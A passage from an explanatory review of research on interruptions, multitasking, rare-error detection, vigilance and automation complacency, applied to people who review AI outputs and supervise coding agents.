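One case suggests how an interruption might cause a miss. The phone interrupted eight of 18 radiologists while they were reading a scan that showed a broken breastbone. One of the eight reported the fracture, compared with six of the other ten. Five of the eight never looked near the breastbone, compared with two of the ten. Perhaps some of those interrupted thought they had already checked that area. But the researchers singled out this case after seeing the results and advise caution about it.

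In a second experiment, a research assistant asked 16 other radiologists to stop and fill in a short form. They took no longer on the interrupted case. The form took slightly less time than the phone call. It also required no scan reading, so it may have interfered less with their memory of the scan. If so, a reviewer who stops to read another agent's code may have more trouble resuming than one who stops to answer a question unrelated to code. This experiment could not measure missed abnormalities, because the cases it compared contained no important ones.

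In both experiments, radiologists spent more of the half-minute after an interruption looking at their dictated report and less looking at the scan. They were probably checking what they had already covered. None of them restarted the case.

### Errors in interrupted prescribing

Studies of people at work find more harm. Drew and colleagues cite research by Balint and others that found more disagreements over radiologists' readings on shifts with more phone calls. Johanna Westbrook and her colleagues looked at individual tasks in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue and working memory capacity* (2018). They followed 36 emergency physicians for a total of 120 hours. In that time, 28 of the physicians wrote 239 medication orders, in which the researchers found 208 errors.

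Physicians' error rate was 2.82 times as high when somebody interrupted them during prescribing (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49) and 1.86 times as high when they were multitasking (1.35 to 2.56). The intervals overlap, so the study does not show that interruptions are worse than multitasking.

Westbrook and colleagues did not assign interruptions at random, so errors and interruptions could rise together even if neither caused the other. They accounted for differences such as seniority, workload and sleep, but an order for a complicated patient takes longer to write, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the physician more chances to make a mistake.

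The radiology experiments, by contrast, assigned interruptions at random but used only one or two mild ones. Several radiologists told Drew and colleagues that real interruptions were worse, especially when several came in a row or made them leave the room. The experiments therefore show that an interruption can slow radiologists down, at least the first time it happens. Errors probably increase in busier conditions, but the size of the increase is unknown. The ratio of 2.82 also shouldn't be applied to reviewing AI outputs, because physicians writing prescriptions are producing something rather than checking what an AI system has produced.

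### Running several coding agents at once

Developers who run several coding agents interrupt themselves on purpose. Waiting for the agent is one of the seven stages of supervision that Park and colleagues identified, and a developer can fill the wait by starting another agent. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. On average, participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running and 49% with one. When they ran several, they most often ran three.

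All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One forgot what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it. Participants often missed an agent's questions and errors, and found it stuck when they next looked. To cope, 11 divided the work so that agents would not interfere with one another, and 10 arranged their screens to show every session at a glance. Seven kept text files recording decisions and results. These files help people resume, as the memory-for-goals account predicts, but they can also take the place of checking, as with one developer who relied on them and said, "I'm not looking at code."

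Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that works alongside coding agents. It shows which tasks depend on each other, logs each session and has a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for an answer. In a controlled comparison, sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without, for up to 20 minutes per app. Each app came with six tickets (short descriptions of changes to make).

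| Outcome | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Developers also felt no more successful at redirecting the agents when they stepped in.

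Long and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants caught. They left code review out of the tasks so that participants could concentrate on coordination. They counted a ticket as complete after a light check that the code contained the corresponding change, so a developer who accepted a subtly wrong function might have looked faster. One participant who preferred to work without ParallelPilot worried about losing touch with the details and reported "not thinking as hard".

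The study shows that people who are already switching between agents can switch faster and with less effort when a program keeps track for them. It doesn't show whether running agents in parallel is better than running them one at a time, because participants could run several in both conditions.

### Did an AI assistant make Alibaba's best workers multitask?

Customer-service workers at Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, handle several chats at once. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 of them, all with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. They could send, edit or ignore these drafts. On average, workers had 2.7 chats open when a new one began. The average chat lasted 466 seconds, and the worker spent 181 of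 them on other customers.

The assistant made chats slightly faster and raised customers' ratings a little overall. But among the fifth of workers with the best previous ratings, access to it lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Using it also increased the time these workers spent away from each chat by an estimated 23.8%. In the other four groups, time away either fell or showed no clear change. More of the top workers' customers came back within ten minutes with the same problem.

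The claim that AI led the best workers to multitask is therefore partly right. They were already multitasking, and the assistant seems to have made them spend longer in other chats. The evidence is weak, because the increase in time away was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The estimate also compares using the assistant in every chat with never using it. The top workers used it in about 18% of chats, which implies an increase in time away of only about 4%. Ni and colleagues call the link between time away and worse service suggestive, because they randomised access to the assistant, not switching between chats.

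The fall in ratings may also be partly a statistical artefact. Even if they work in the same way, workers with unusually high ratings in one month will tend to have lower ones in the next, and workers with unusually low ratings will tend to improve. The estimated effects follow this pattern, falling with each higher-rated fifth of workers from a gain of 0.81 points for the lowest to the loss of 0.28 for the highest. Ni and colleagues compared workers with and without the assistant, but their main equation adjusts only for changes over time that all workers share, so it would not fully remove changes that differ between high-rated and low-rated workers.

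Whether workers used the AI's suggestions depended very little on whether its diagnosis was right. The top workers used 19.7% of suggestions when the diagnosis matched the problem they eventually recorded, and 15.5% when it did not. If we count a mismatch as an error and ignoring the suggestion as flagging it, their sensitivity (d') was only about 0.16, and that of the lowest-rated fifth was about 0.09. These figures probably understate how well the workers could recognise a wrong diagnosis, because they may have ignored many correct suggestions simply to write their own.

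AI help does not always increase switching. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Taobao experiment with 647 workers, in which an AI agent handled some routine chats by itself under a worker's supervision. Workers with the agent left the chats they handled themselves less often, and for less time, than workers without it. This is probably because the agent took over whole conversations, whereas the earlier assistant only helped with the start of each one.

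### Finishing each review or rotating between them

Suppose four coding agents have each produced a change that takes 15 minutes to review, and some of the agents still have work to do. The reviewer can finish each review before starting the next, or switch to whichever agent needs attention. None of the studies above compared these schedules, so the choice has to rest on what they suggest about the drawbacks of each.

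If she rotates between outputs and splits each review into three parts, she returns to unfinished work eight times. At an assumed two minutes per return, this adds 16 minutes to an hour of reviewing. She may also skip a part she thinks she has read, or read one agent's code with another's requirements in mind. If page nine of an output contradicts page one, a longer gap between reading them gives her more time to forget page one.

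Finishing each review before starting the next avoids most of these problems, although people working with just one agent miss defects too. But the agents have to wait. The last one waits 45 minutes for her review, and one that has stopped to ask a simple question does nothing in the meantime. An agent that has misunderstood its task may produce a lot of work that she will have to throw away.

However, leaving an agent idle is not always a loss. If finished work is already waiting for review, keeping every agent busy just makes the queue longer. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a reviewer needs at least three and a half minutes to read what one agent writes in a minute.

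She should break off a review to answer an agent if

v × w > r + p × L

Here w is how many minutes the agent would otherwise wait, and v is the value of a minute of its time relative to a minute of hers. On the right-hand side, r is how many minutes she needs to resume her review, p is how much the switch raises her chance of missing an error, and L is how many minutes she would lose to that error. Suppose the agent would wait 10 minutes, its time is worth 0.3 of hers, and resuming takes 2 minutes. If switching had no effect on errors, she should answer at once, because 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is more than 2. But if switching adds one percentage point to her chance of missing an error that would take five hours to repair, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 0.01 × 300 = 5, and she should finish first. The decision depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for code review.

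Switching to an agent is easiest to justify when it is going wrong or is about to do something the reviewer can't easily undo. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers who chose to take over a chat early put more effort into it and limited the fall in service quality better than workers called in by an algorithm after the customer had become upset. Workers chose when to step in, so the chats they took over early may have been easier to fix, but the result fits the case for acting before a problem grows.

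Rotating between outputs also does little harm when the reviewer would otherwise be idle, for example while tests run on the change she is reviewing. If two agents have edited the same file, she may do better to read their changes together, because each change affects whether the other is correct.

In most other cases, she can let questions wait until she reaches the end of a file, then answer them all at once. If she has to leave in the middle, she should write down what she was checking, what she suspected and where she stopped. Leroy and Theresa Glomb (2018) found that people who briefly planned their return to an unfinished task had less attention residue and did better on the interrupting task. When she comes back, she should start reading a little before the place she marked, since she may have been thinking about the interruption before she left.

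## Rare errors and reduced checking of reliable systems

As AI systems improve, a reviewer reads more sound outputs for each flawed one, and that alone can make her more likely to miss the flawed one. This is the *prevalence effect*: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People also detect less the longer they monitor for targets, which is called the *vigilance decrement*. Those who supervise a system that usually works may also check it too little to catch its failures, which is called *automation complacency*.

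A rater reviewing her two-hundredth answer of the afternoon while listening to a podcast may experience all of these effects at once. We can't tell from her misses which one caused them, but the cause affects what would help. A break might help if she has been watching too long, but errors will still be rare when she returns. If the podcast is drawing her attention away from a system she trusts, turning off the podcast should help more than a break.

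### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects, much like the contents of an X-rayed bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that other researchers have found similar results when people search for a T among Ls, and that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

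Rarity seems to change mainly how people decide and when they stop looking, rather than how well they can tell a tool from other objects. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms. Ben, the distracted reviewer who wanted more evidence before objecting, showed the same pattern. People also give up sooner on displays that contain no target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) therefore proposed that rarity changes both the criterion for calling an object a target and a *quitting threshold*, which determines how long people search before they answer "nothing here".

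Early quitting doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people look for a common target and a rare one at the same time, and miss the rare one more often. They are equally alert for both and stop searching at the same point, so general tiredness and early quitting should affect both targets. Some misses are slips of the hand, because people who have pressed "absent" many times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. People catch some of these slips when they are allowed to correct their last answer, but Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that they still often missed some types of rare target.

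How rare each kind of error is may matter, as well as how rare errors are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a mobile game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The items looked different from one another, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. By analogy, a code reviewer who often finds missing error messages may still overlook the one function that sends passwords to a log file.

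Researchers have had trouble reducing the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and his colleagues, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common, with feedback after each of those trials. It also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports some success with planting known targets throughout the task, again with feedback. However, when people were looking for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted target was that letter. Seeding code with missing error messages may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice leaked passwords.

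### Does mind-wandering cause the prevalence effect?

Long runs of displays without a target are boring, so people may miss rare targets partly because their minds have wandered. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. A T appeared on 10% of the displays for 27 of them and on 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

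People missed more Ts and raised more false alarms when their minds had wandered. Mind-wandering therefore seems to reduce sensitivity, whereas rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target. In most of the analyses, adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind-wandering did little to improve its predictions. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind-wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect.

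Even that conclusion may be too strong. Each participant saw only one level of prevalence, and the models gave each participant a separate baseline accuracy. Those baselines can account for a difference between the two groups, so a model that left out prevalence could still predict well even if rarity had a direct effect. The researchers also measured mind-wandering but did not manipulate it, and some people may be prone both to mind-wandering and to missing targets.

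Nobody in this experiment had a second task. If a podcast or a chat window distracts reviewers as private thoughts do, multitasking when errors are rare could make them both less willing to flag an error, because of the rarity, and less able to detect one, because of the distraction. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the rarity of errors and the second task.

### Why accuracy hides missed errors

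Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are flawed. If she catches 80% of the flawed ones, she lets 4 through. If a second task lowers her detection rate to 60%, she lets 8 through. But if she never flags a sound output, her accuracy falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 98.0%.

| Share of flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 980) | Flawed outputs let through (of 20) | Accuracy |
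|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 60% | 0 | 8 | 99.2% |
| 80% | 49 (5%) | 4 | 94.7% |
| 60% | 10 (1%) | 8 | 98.2% |
| 0% (approves everything) | 0 | 20 | 98.0% |

Accuracy can improve even as more errors get through. From the third row to the fourth, the reviewer becomes less willing to flag outputs. Her sensitivity hardly changes (2.49 and 2.58), but her accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points while she misses twice as many errors.

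Becoming stricter when errors are rare is the right response if all mistakes cost the same. In signal detection theory, a reviewer does best to flag an output when her impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of outputs that are flawed. With equal costs, β is 1 when half of the outputs are flawed and 49 when 2% are. Ana, the focused reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.12, would then maximise her accuracy by catching only about 22% of the errors. That would make her right about 98.3% of the time, barely better than approving everything.

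If a missed error does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, β returns to 1. Ana should then catch about 86% of the errors but also raise about 142 false alarms. So people who miss rare targets aren't necessarily careless. They may have set their criterion to be right as often as possible, which is the wrong aim if missing one bad refund rule does far more harm than rereading a good one.

### Detection that falls with time on task

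The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection during a session while the share of signals stays the same. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

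Signals are usually rare in vigilance tasks too. Grier (2003) reports that they typically make up 2% to 5% of events in the laboratory, and possibly less outside it. A reviewer who misses rare errors at the end of a shift may be missing them both because they are rare and because attention has declined over time. To separate the two effects, a researcher could seed errors at the same rate throughout the shift and compare the share missed in the first hour with the share missed in the last.

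Part of the decrement often occurs because people require more evidence before they report a signal, as with the prevalence effect. But Parasuraman showed in 1979 that their ability to distinguish signals from non-signals also falls when events come quickly and each must be compared with a standard held in memory. A reviewer who checks one refund rule after another against a memorized policy meets the memory condition, and she may also meet the speed condition if she is paid by the item.

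The jumps in Mackworth's clock test lasted only an instant, whereas an AI answer stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes the same difference between vigilance experiments and medical screening. The clock test is probably a better guide to how well someone watches an agent's commands scroll past than to how well she reads a finished diff. A reviewer can reread a line of the diff that she read inattentively, but she has to realise that she should.

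Researchers disagree about whether people miss things on monitoring tasks because the work demands too little of them or too much. Many used to regard these tasks as tedious but undemanding, while Grier argues that they take effort. A light second task, such as quiet music, is more likely to help if the misses come from boredom than if they come from the effort of monitoring.

People's attention can drift while they supervise an autopilot, even when they don't trust it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people watch an automated aircraft steer around obstacles and step in when it chose the wrong side. On one day it chose wrongly on 40% of trials, and on another day on 7%. Participants trusted it less when it erred more often, but their minds did not wander significantly less. Time had a clearer effect, with thoughts unrelated to the task rising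 from 30% of their reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability, and an autopilot that errs on 7% of trials still errs often enough to give people a reason to watch it.

The time since a person's last action also affects how quickly they respond. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge an autopilot's decisions for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between decisions. People responded more slowly after longer gaps, in an analysis that accounted for how far into the session they were. The researchers left out trials with no response, so the results don't show whether longer gaps led people to miss decisions altogether. An overseer whose agent asks for approval once an hour might be slow to take in the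 request, even at the start of her day.

### Monitoring an automated system while doing something else

The classic experiments on automation complacency compared people who only had to monitor a system with people who also had other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. While they did this, an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and participants had to respond to any it missed.

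For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25% (14 or 9 out of every 16). For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose routine had variable reliability, with average detection rates of 33% and 82%. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report that people caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did the same monitoring by hand.

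In the other experiment, participants' only task was to monitor the engine routine. They caught nearly all of its failures, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable.

Neither the rarity of failures nor time on task explains these results well. The two constant-reliability conditions together had as many failures as the variable ones, so failures were no rarer overall. Time on task can't explain why people did so much better when monitoring was their only job, because they faced the same kind of session. Complacency in this sense seems to require something else competing for attention, so it matters a lot for reviewers who multitask.

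The second experiment, however, may have been too easy to show an effect of reliability. Participants watched only a few gauges, and even half-hearted monitors may have caught everything. Reading an agent's code is much harder, so even a fully attentive reviewer may not do as well as those participants.

Later research has supported the main finding. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a session, and fewer people caught the failure when it came late than when it came early, so complacency and the vigilance decrement can combine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. It also reviews eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked at the automated part of the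 display less often. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so putting an agent's output in the middle of a reviewer's monitor may not be enough to make her check it.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined this evidence into a single account, in which people with both manual and automated tasks shift their attention towards the manual ones. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey think the same failure of attention contributes to *automation bias*, in which people follow a system's wrong advice because they haven't checked it against other information. A developer who writes one function by hand while an agent writes another is in much the same position as the participants with the joystick.

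In real accidents, overreliance on automation is usually hard to separate from distraction. Gouraud and colleagues mention an Eastern Airlines crash in which the crew were preoccupied with a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was descending. They may have relied too much on the autopilot, but the light would also have distracted them if they had been flying by hand.

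### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything all the time, and a person with other work should spend less time checking a source that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that source fails. A researcher can call her complacent only after showing that she checked less often than she should have.

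A simple model makes the objection precise. Suppose an overseer answers email while an agent works, and glances at the agent every T minutes. Each glance costs her k minutes. The agent goes wrong λ times a minute on average, and each minute before she notices costs her h minutes of repairs. If failures come at random, each one lasts T/2 minutes on average before her next glance, so

cost per minute = k/T + λhT/2

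She minimises this cost by choosing

T = √(2k / λh)

If a glance takes six seconds, the agent goes wrong once every 100 minutes, and h is 1, the reviewer should check the agent every 4.5 minutes. If the agent goes wrong a quarter as often, she should check it every 8.9 minutes.

Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the reviewer notices it within two minutes. The reviewer would score about 45% with the first agent and 22% with the better one. The lower score would look like complacency, although she sampled both agents perfectly. Yet she would miss fewer failures with the better agent (about 1.9 in 1,000 minutes, against 5.5), because it fails less often.

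*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, the optimal division of attention doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored in a way that was further from this optimum. That is better evidence of complacency than a low detection rate, but it depends on the penalties the model assigns. In the simple calculation above, by contrast, greater reliability justifies fewer glances.

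A person can also check a system as often as her beliefs about it justify, but those beliefs can be wrong. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind when it changed, and depended heavily on the adviser's latest answer.

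Without the feedback those students had, a reviewer can also underestimate how often the system errs. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and she catches 12, the error rate looks like 1.2% to her instead of 2%. When distraction makes her miss more errors, the system seems more reliable, which seems to justify checking it even less.

Researchers could distinguish sensible sampling from complacency by recording what each reviewer opens and for how long, then changing one condition at a time. A sensible reviewer should check more when she knows that errors have become more common or more harmful. She should concentrate on the riskiest outputs, checking a change to the payment system more carefully than a change to a button's colour. How much she checks should also depend on the importance of her other task. Reading an agent's work less often may be sensible while she is fixing an urgent fault,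 but it is hard to defend if she is watching television.

Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online workers a questionnaire about their attitudes to monitoring. Workers with more complacent attitudes said they would check automation less often in imaginary situations, with a correlation of −0.42. The study did not observe actual checking, so it cannot show whether these workers would check less in practice.

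### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts sounds like evidence that they have stopped paying attention. It could also mean that nearly all the requests deserve approval. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, H the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, and F the share of harmless ones they refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

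Suppose 1% of an agent's requests to run commands are dangerous. A user who refuses all of those, and 2% of the harmless ones because she would like the agent to do something else, approves 97.0% of requests. Another user who refuses 3% of requests at random, without reading any, also approves 97.0%, including, on average, 97 of every 100 dangerous ones.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't accept everything it proposes. This doesn't show that they read the prompts less carefully than the plans, because people may have more reasons to object to a plan. A plan covers more decisions, and asking for changes at that stage takes little effort.

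The dangerous command that Anthropic's research vendor planted is much stronger evidence, because the right answer was known. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If they also refused 3% of harmless requests, as users in general seem to, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, which means some ability to tell the dangerous command from harmless ones, and their criterion would be about 1.5, which means a strong bias towards approval. These figures are only a rough guess, because the 3% comes from other people in ordinary use and includes any dangerous requests they refused.

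Skipping a prompt can be sensible when little is at stake. Reading one is worth the time if

p × s × L > k

where s is the chance that reading reveals the danger, L is the time a dangerous command would cost, and k is the time it takes to read the prompt. If reading takes 10 seconds, one request in 1,000 is dangerous and she would recognise the danger 80% of the time, reading pays only when the damage would take more than about three and a half hours to repair. A change to a file that she can restore in a minute falls far below that, whereas a command that could delete a customer database is well above it. A user who approves both within a second is not saving effort sensibly, even if her approval rate is the same as that of a user who stops to read the second.

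## How review differs from driving and from listening

Much of the best-known evidence on divided attention comes from people who talk on the phone while driving, or who hear two voices at once. Checking an AI answer is quite different from either task. Reviewers can usually reread a sentence, which gives them a second look that drivers don't get. But they may never find out that they missed a silent defect, whereas a driver who brakes too late may find out within a second.

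### Talking on the phone at the wheel

In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) had 48 students use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, as a simple stand-in for driving. Every 10 to 20 seconds the target flashed red or green, and the students had to press a button quickly if it was red. Those who discussed a news story over the phone missed more than twice as many red flashes as they did without the call, and reacted more slowly to the ones they saw. A hands-free phone was no better than a handheld one. Listening slowed the students' reactions, and talking slowed them more.

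Listening to the radio had no reliable effect. Listening to a book on tape had none either, even among 16 students who followed it closely enough to score at least 90% on a quiz. They missed 2.6% of the red lights while listening and 1.7% otherwise, or roughly 12 and 8 lights across the whole group. With so few misses, the experiment could not have detected a modest increase.

In a second experiment, 24 students heard a word over the phone every three seconds. Their steering did not reliably worsen when they repeated each word, but it did when they had to think of a new word beginning with its last letter (such as "robot" after "molar"), especially on a difficult course. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from working out what to say. That could also explain why listening was harmful in a conversation but not when the driver was listening to a book, since conversation requires preparing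 a reply.

A phone conversation can slow a driver's reactions, even though driving is a more practised skill than chasing a target with a joystick. In *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*, Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) put 40 students in a realistic simulator behind a car that kept braking. In heavy traffic, drivers on a hands-free phone took 1,112 milliseconds to brake, compared with 933 without a call. They also left about 3.5 metres more room, but this was not enough to compensate at 100 km/h, where the extra delay uses up about 5 metres if both cars brake equally hard. All three collisions in the study happened during phone conversations in heavy traffic.

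In another experiment, 20 students wore an eye tracker while driving through a simulated suburb, sometimes while on the phone, and then took a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. They had looked at about two-thirds of the billboards whether or not they were on the phone. They recognised 50% of the billboards they had looked at during drives without a call and 24% of those they had looked at during drives with one.

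Strayer and colleagues concluded that the conversation had drawn attention away from things directly in front of the drivers' eyes. However, the drivers could have noticed a billboard without storing it in memory, since divided attention also weakens memory for things people notice. To get closer to what people see at the time, the researchers briefly showed words during the joystick task and later measured how quickly people could identify the same words as a mask of dots cleared. Responses took more than three seconds and were about 60 milliseconds slower for words shown during a phone call. That supports the researchers' conclusion, but the effect is small and the test still depends on a form of memory.

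### A clown on a unicycle and messages on the windscreen

Pedestrians talking on the phone can miss even a clown on a unicycle. Ira Hyman and his colleagues (2009) had one ride near a busy path, then questioned people who had walked by. Language Log's *That queerest of all the queer things* reports that 2 of 24 phone users saw the clown, compared with 12 of 21 people talking to a companion. The New England Skeptical Society (2009) gives higher figures: 25% of phone users noticed the clown, as did 51% of people walking alone, 61% of people listening to music and 71% of people in pairs.

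Both sets of figures may be right. Now I Know's *Beware of the Unicycling Clown* explains that the researchers first asked people whether they had seen anything unusual, then asked about the clown directly. Some phone users said they had seen him only after the second question. Hyman's team did not decide who made a call, so phone users may have differed from other walkers in other ways. A walking companion can also point out a clown, which someone on the other end of a call can't do.

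Unlike Hyman's pedestrians, who had no reason to expect a clown, the drivers in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) knew what to watch for. Twenty-four people followed a car along a closed road while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. They also had to call out when the car ahead lit its central brake light, or when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small grey board at the roadside.

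Drivers missed 42 of the 576 lights and objects and responded late to another 18. The eye tracker gave usable data for 38 of the misses. In 33 of those, the driver had looked at the light or object, and 29 of the 33 involved brake lights. The drivers still stayed in their lane throughout.

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard call these 33 cases inattentional blindness, but the drivers expected the brake light, so by Hults and colleagues' definition the cases are failures of divided attention. That makes them more relevant to reviewers, who also expect errors. The eye-tracking result is somewhat uncertain because the messages appeared in the same line of sight as the brake light. The tracker may have recorded some drivers as looking at the light when they were reading the text in front of it.

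Drivers' odds of noticing a light or object in time were three to five times higher without a message than with one. Longer messages seemed to do more harm than shorter ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Nobody completely missed the mannequin, perhaps because a child matters more to a driver than a grey board does. But the mannequin was also 1.2 metres tall, compared with 18 centimetres for the board, and stayed in view much longer than the brake light, which went off after about two seconds.

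### What listeners keep from a voice they ignore

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech* (1953), Colin Cherry studied how people follow one voice when another is speaking. He played a different message into each ear and asked people to repeat one aloud as they heard it. They found this easy, but afterwards they could say almost nothing about the other message. When it switched from English to German partway through, they assumed it had been English all along.

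Listeners could not report a single word or phrase from the ignored sound, but they did retain some of its features. They knew that it was speech, nearly always noticed when a woman's voice replaced a man's, and always noticed a steady tone. A few thought that speech played backwards had "something queer about it", while others took it for normal speech.

However, listeners can sometimes pick up meaning from the ignored ear. In another test, Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a long delay between them, then gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all the listeners eventually realised that the two messages were the same. They recognised words in the ignored ear when those words matched the message they were already following.

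Neville Moray found in 1959 that people can also hear their own name in a message they are ignoring. Vaia's *Auditory attention*, a study guide, reports that his listeners heard 20 of 39 instructions that contained their name and 4 of 36 that did not. *A Preregistered Replication and Extension of the Cocktail Party Phenomenon* (Röer and Cowan, 2020) found that 29% of participants noticed their name. Those who noticed it made more mistakes around that time in the message they were repeating, which suggests that the name had pulled their attention away. Other unexpected words did not have this effect.

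Other experiments give very different rates. *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* reports that 52% of 81 people detected their name. In *Are They Calling My Name?*, all but one participant did, even though participants correctly answered nearly 89% of questions about the story they were meant to follow. The rate probably depends on how fully the main task occupies people, how often the name occurs, and how researchers ask about it.

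These results are hard to explain if attention is a filter that completely blocks the ignored message. The Open University describes Anne Treisman's alternative, *attenuation*, in which the filter only weakens the ignored message. Most of its words become too faint to notice, but a person's own name can still get through because it needs so little signal. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) argued instead that people analyse everything they hear and select what matters afterwards. Treisman's account more easily explains why unexpected words fail to attract attention, though people could in principle analyse such words and then discard them as unimportant.

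Both theories assume that listeners ignore one of the messages. Hults and colleagues point out that these experiments can't rule out that listeners deliberately gave the "ignored" message some attention. A listener may briefly switch to the other ear, just as a reviewer may briefly stop reading to follow a podcast. Cherry also questioned his listeners afterwards, so they could have forgotten words they had heard.

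### Six differences

| | Driving or walking | Repeating one of two messages | Reviewing AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace? | Mostly the road | The recording | Usually the reviewer |
| Can the person look or listen again? | Rarely | No | Usually |
| Does a miss produce feedback? | Sometimes, at once | Not for the ignored message | Rarely, and often late |
| How automatic is the skill? | Steering is, spotting hazards less so | Repeating words soon is | Reading words is, checking them isn't |
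| Do both tasks use language? | Usually only the second task | Yes | Yes, if the second task involves speech |
| Does the person know the target beforehand? | A brake light, but not a clown | Their own name, but little else | The kind of error at best |

A reviewer who controls her pace can slow down when she takes on a second task instead of missing errors, as Büttner's participants seem to have done when they added numbers while judging statements. This makes review less vulnerable than driving, provided she slows down enough. The drivers in the simulator could also adjust somewhat, but they didn't adjust enough. A rater paid by the answer has an incentive to adjust even less.

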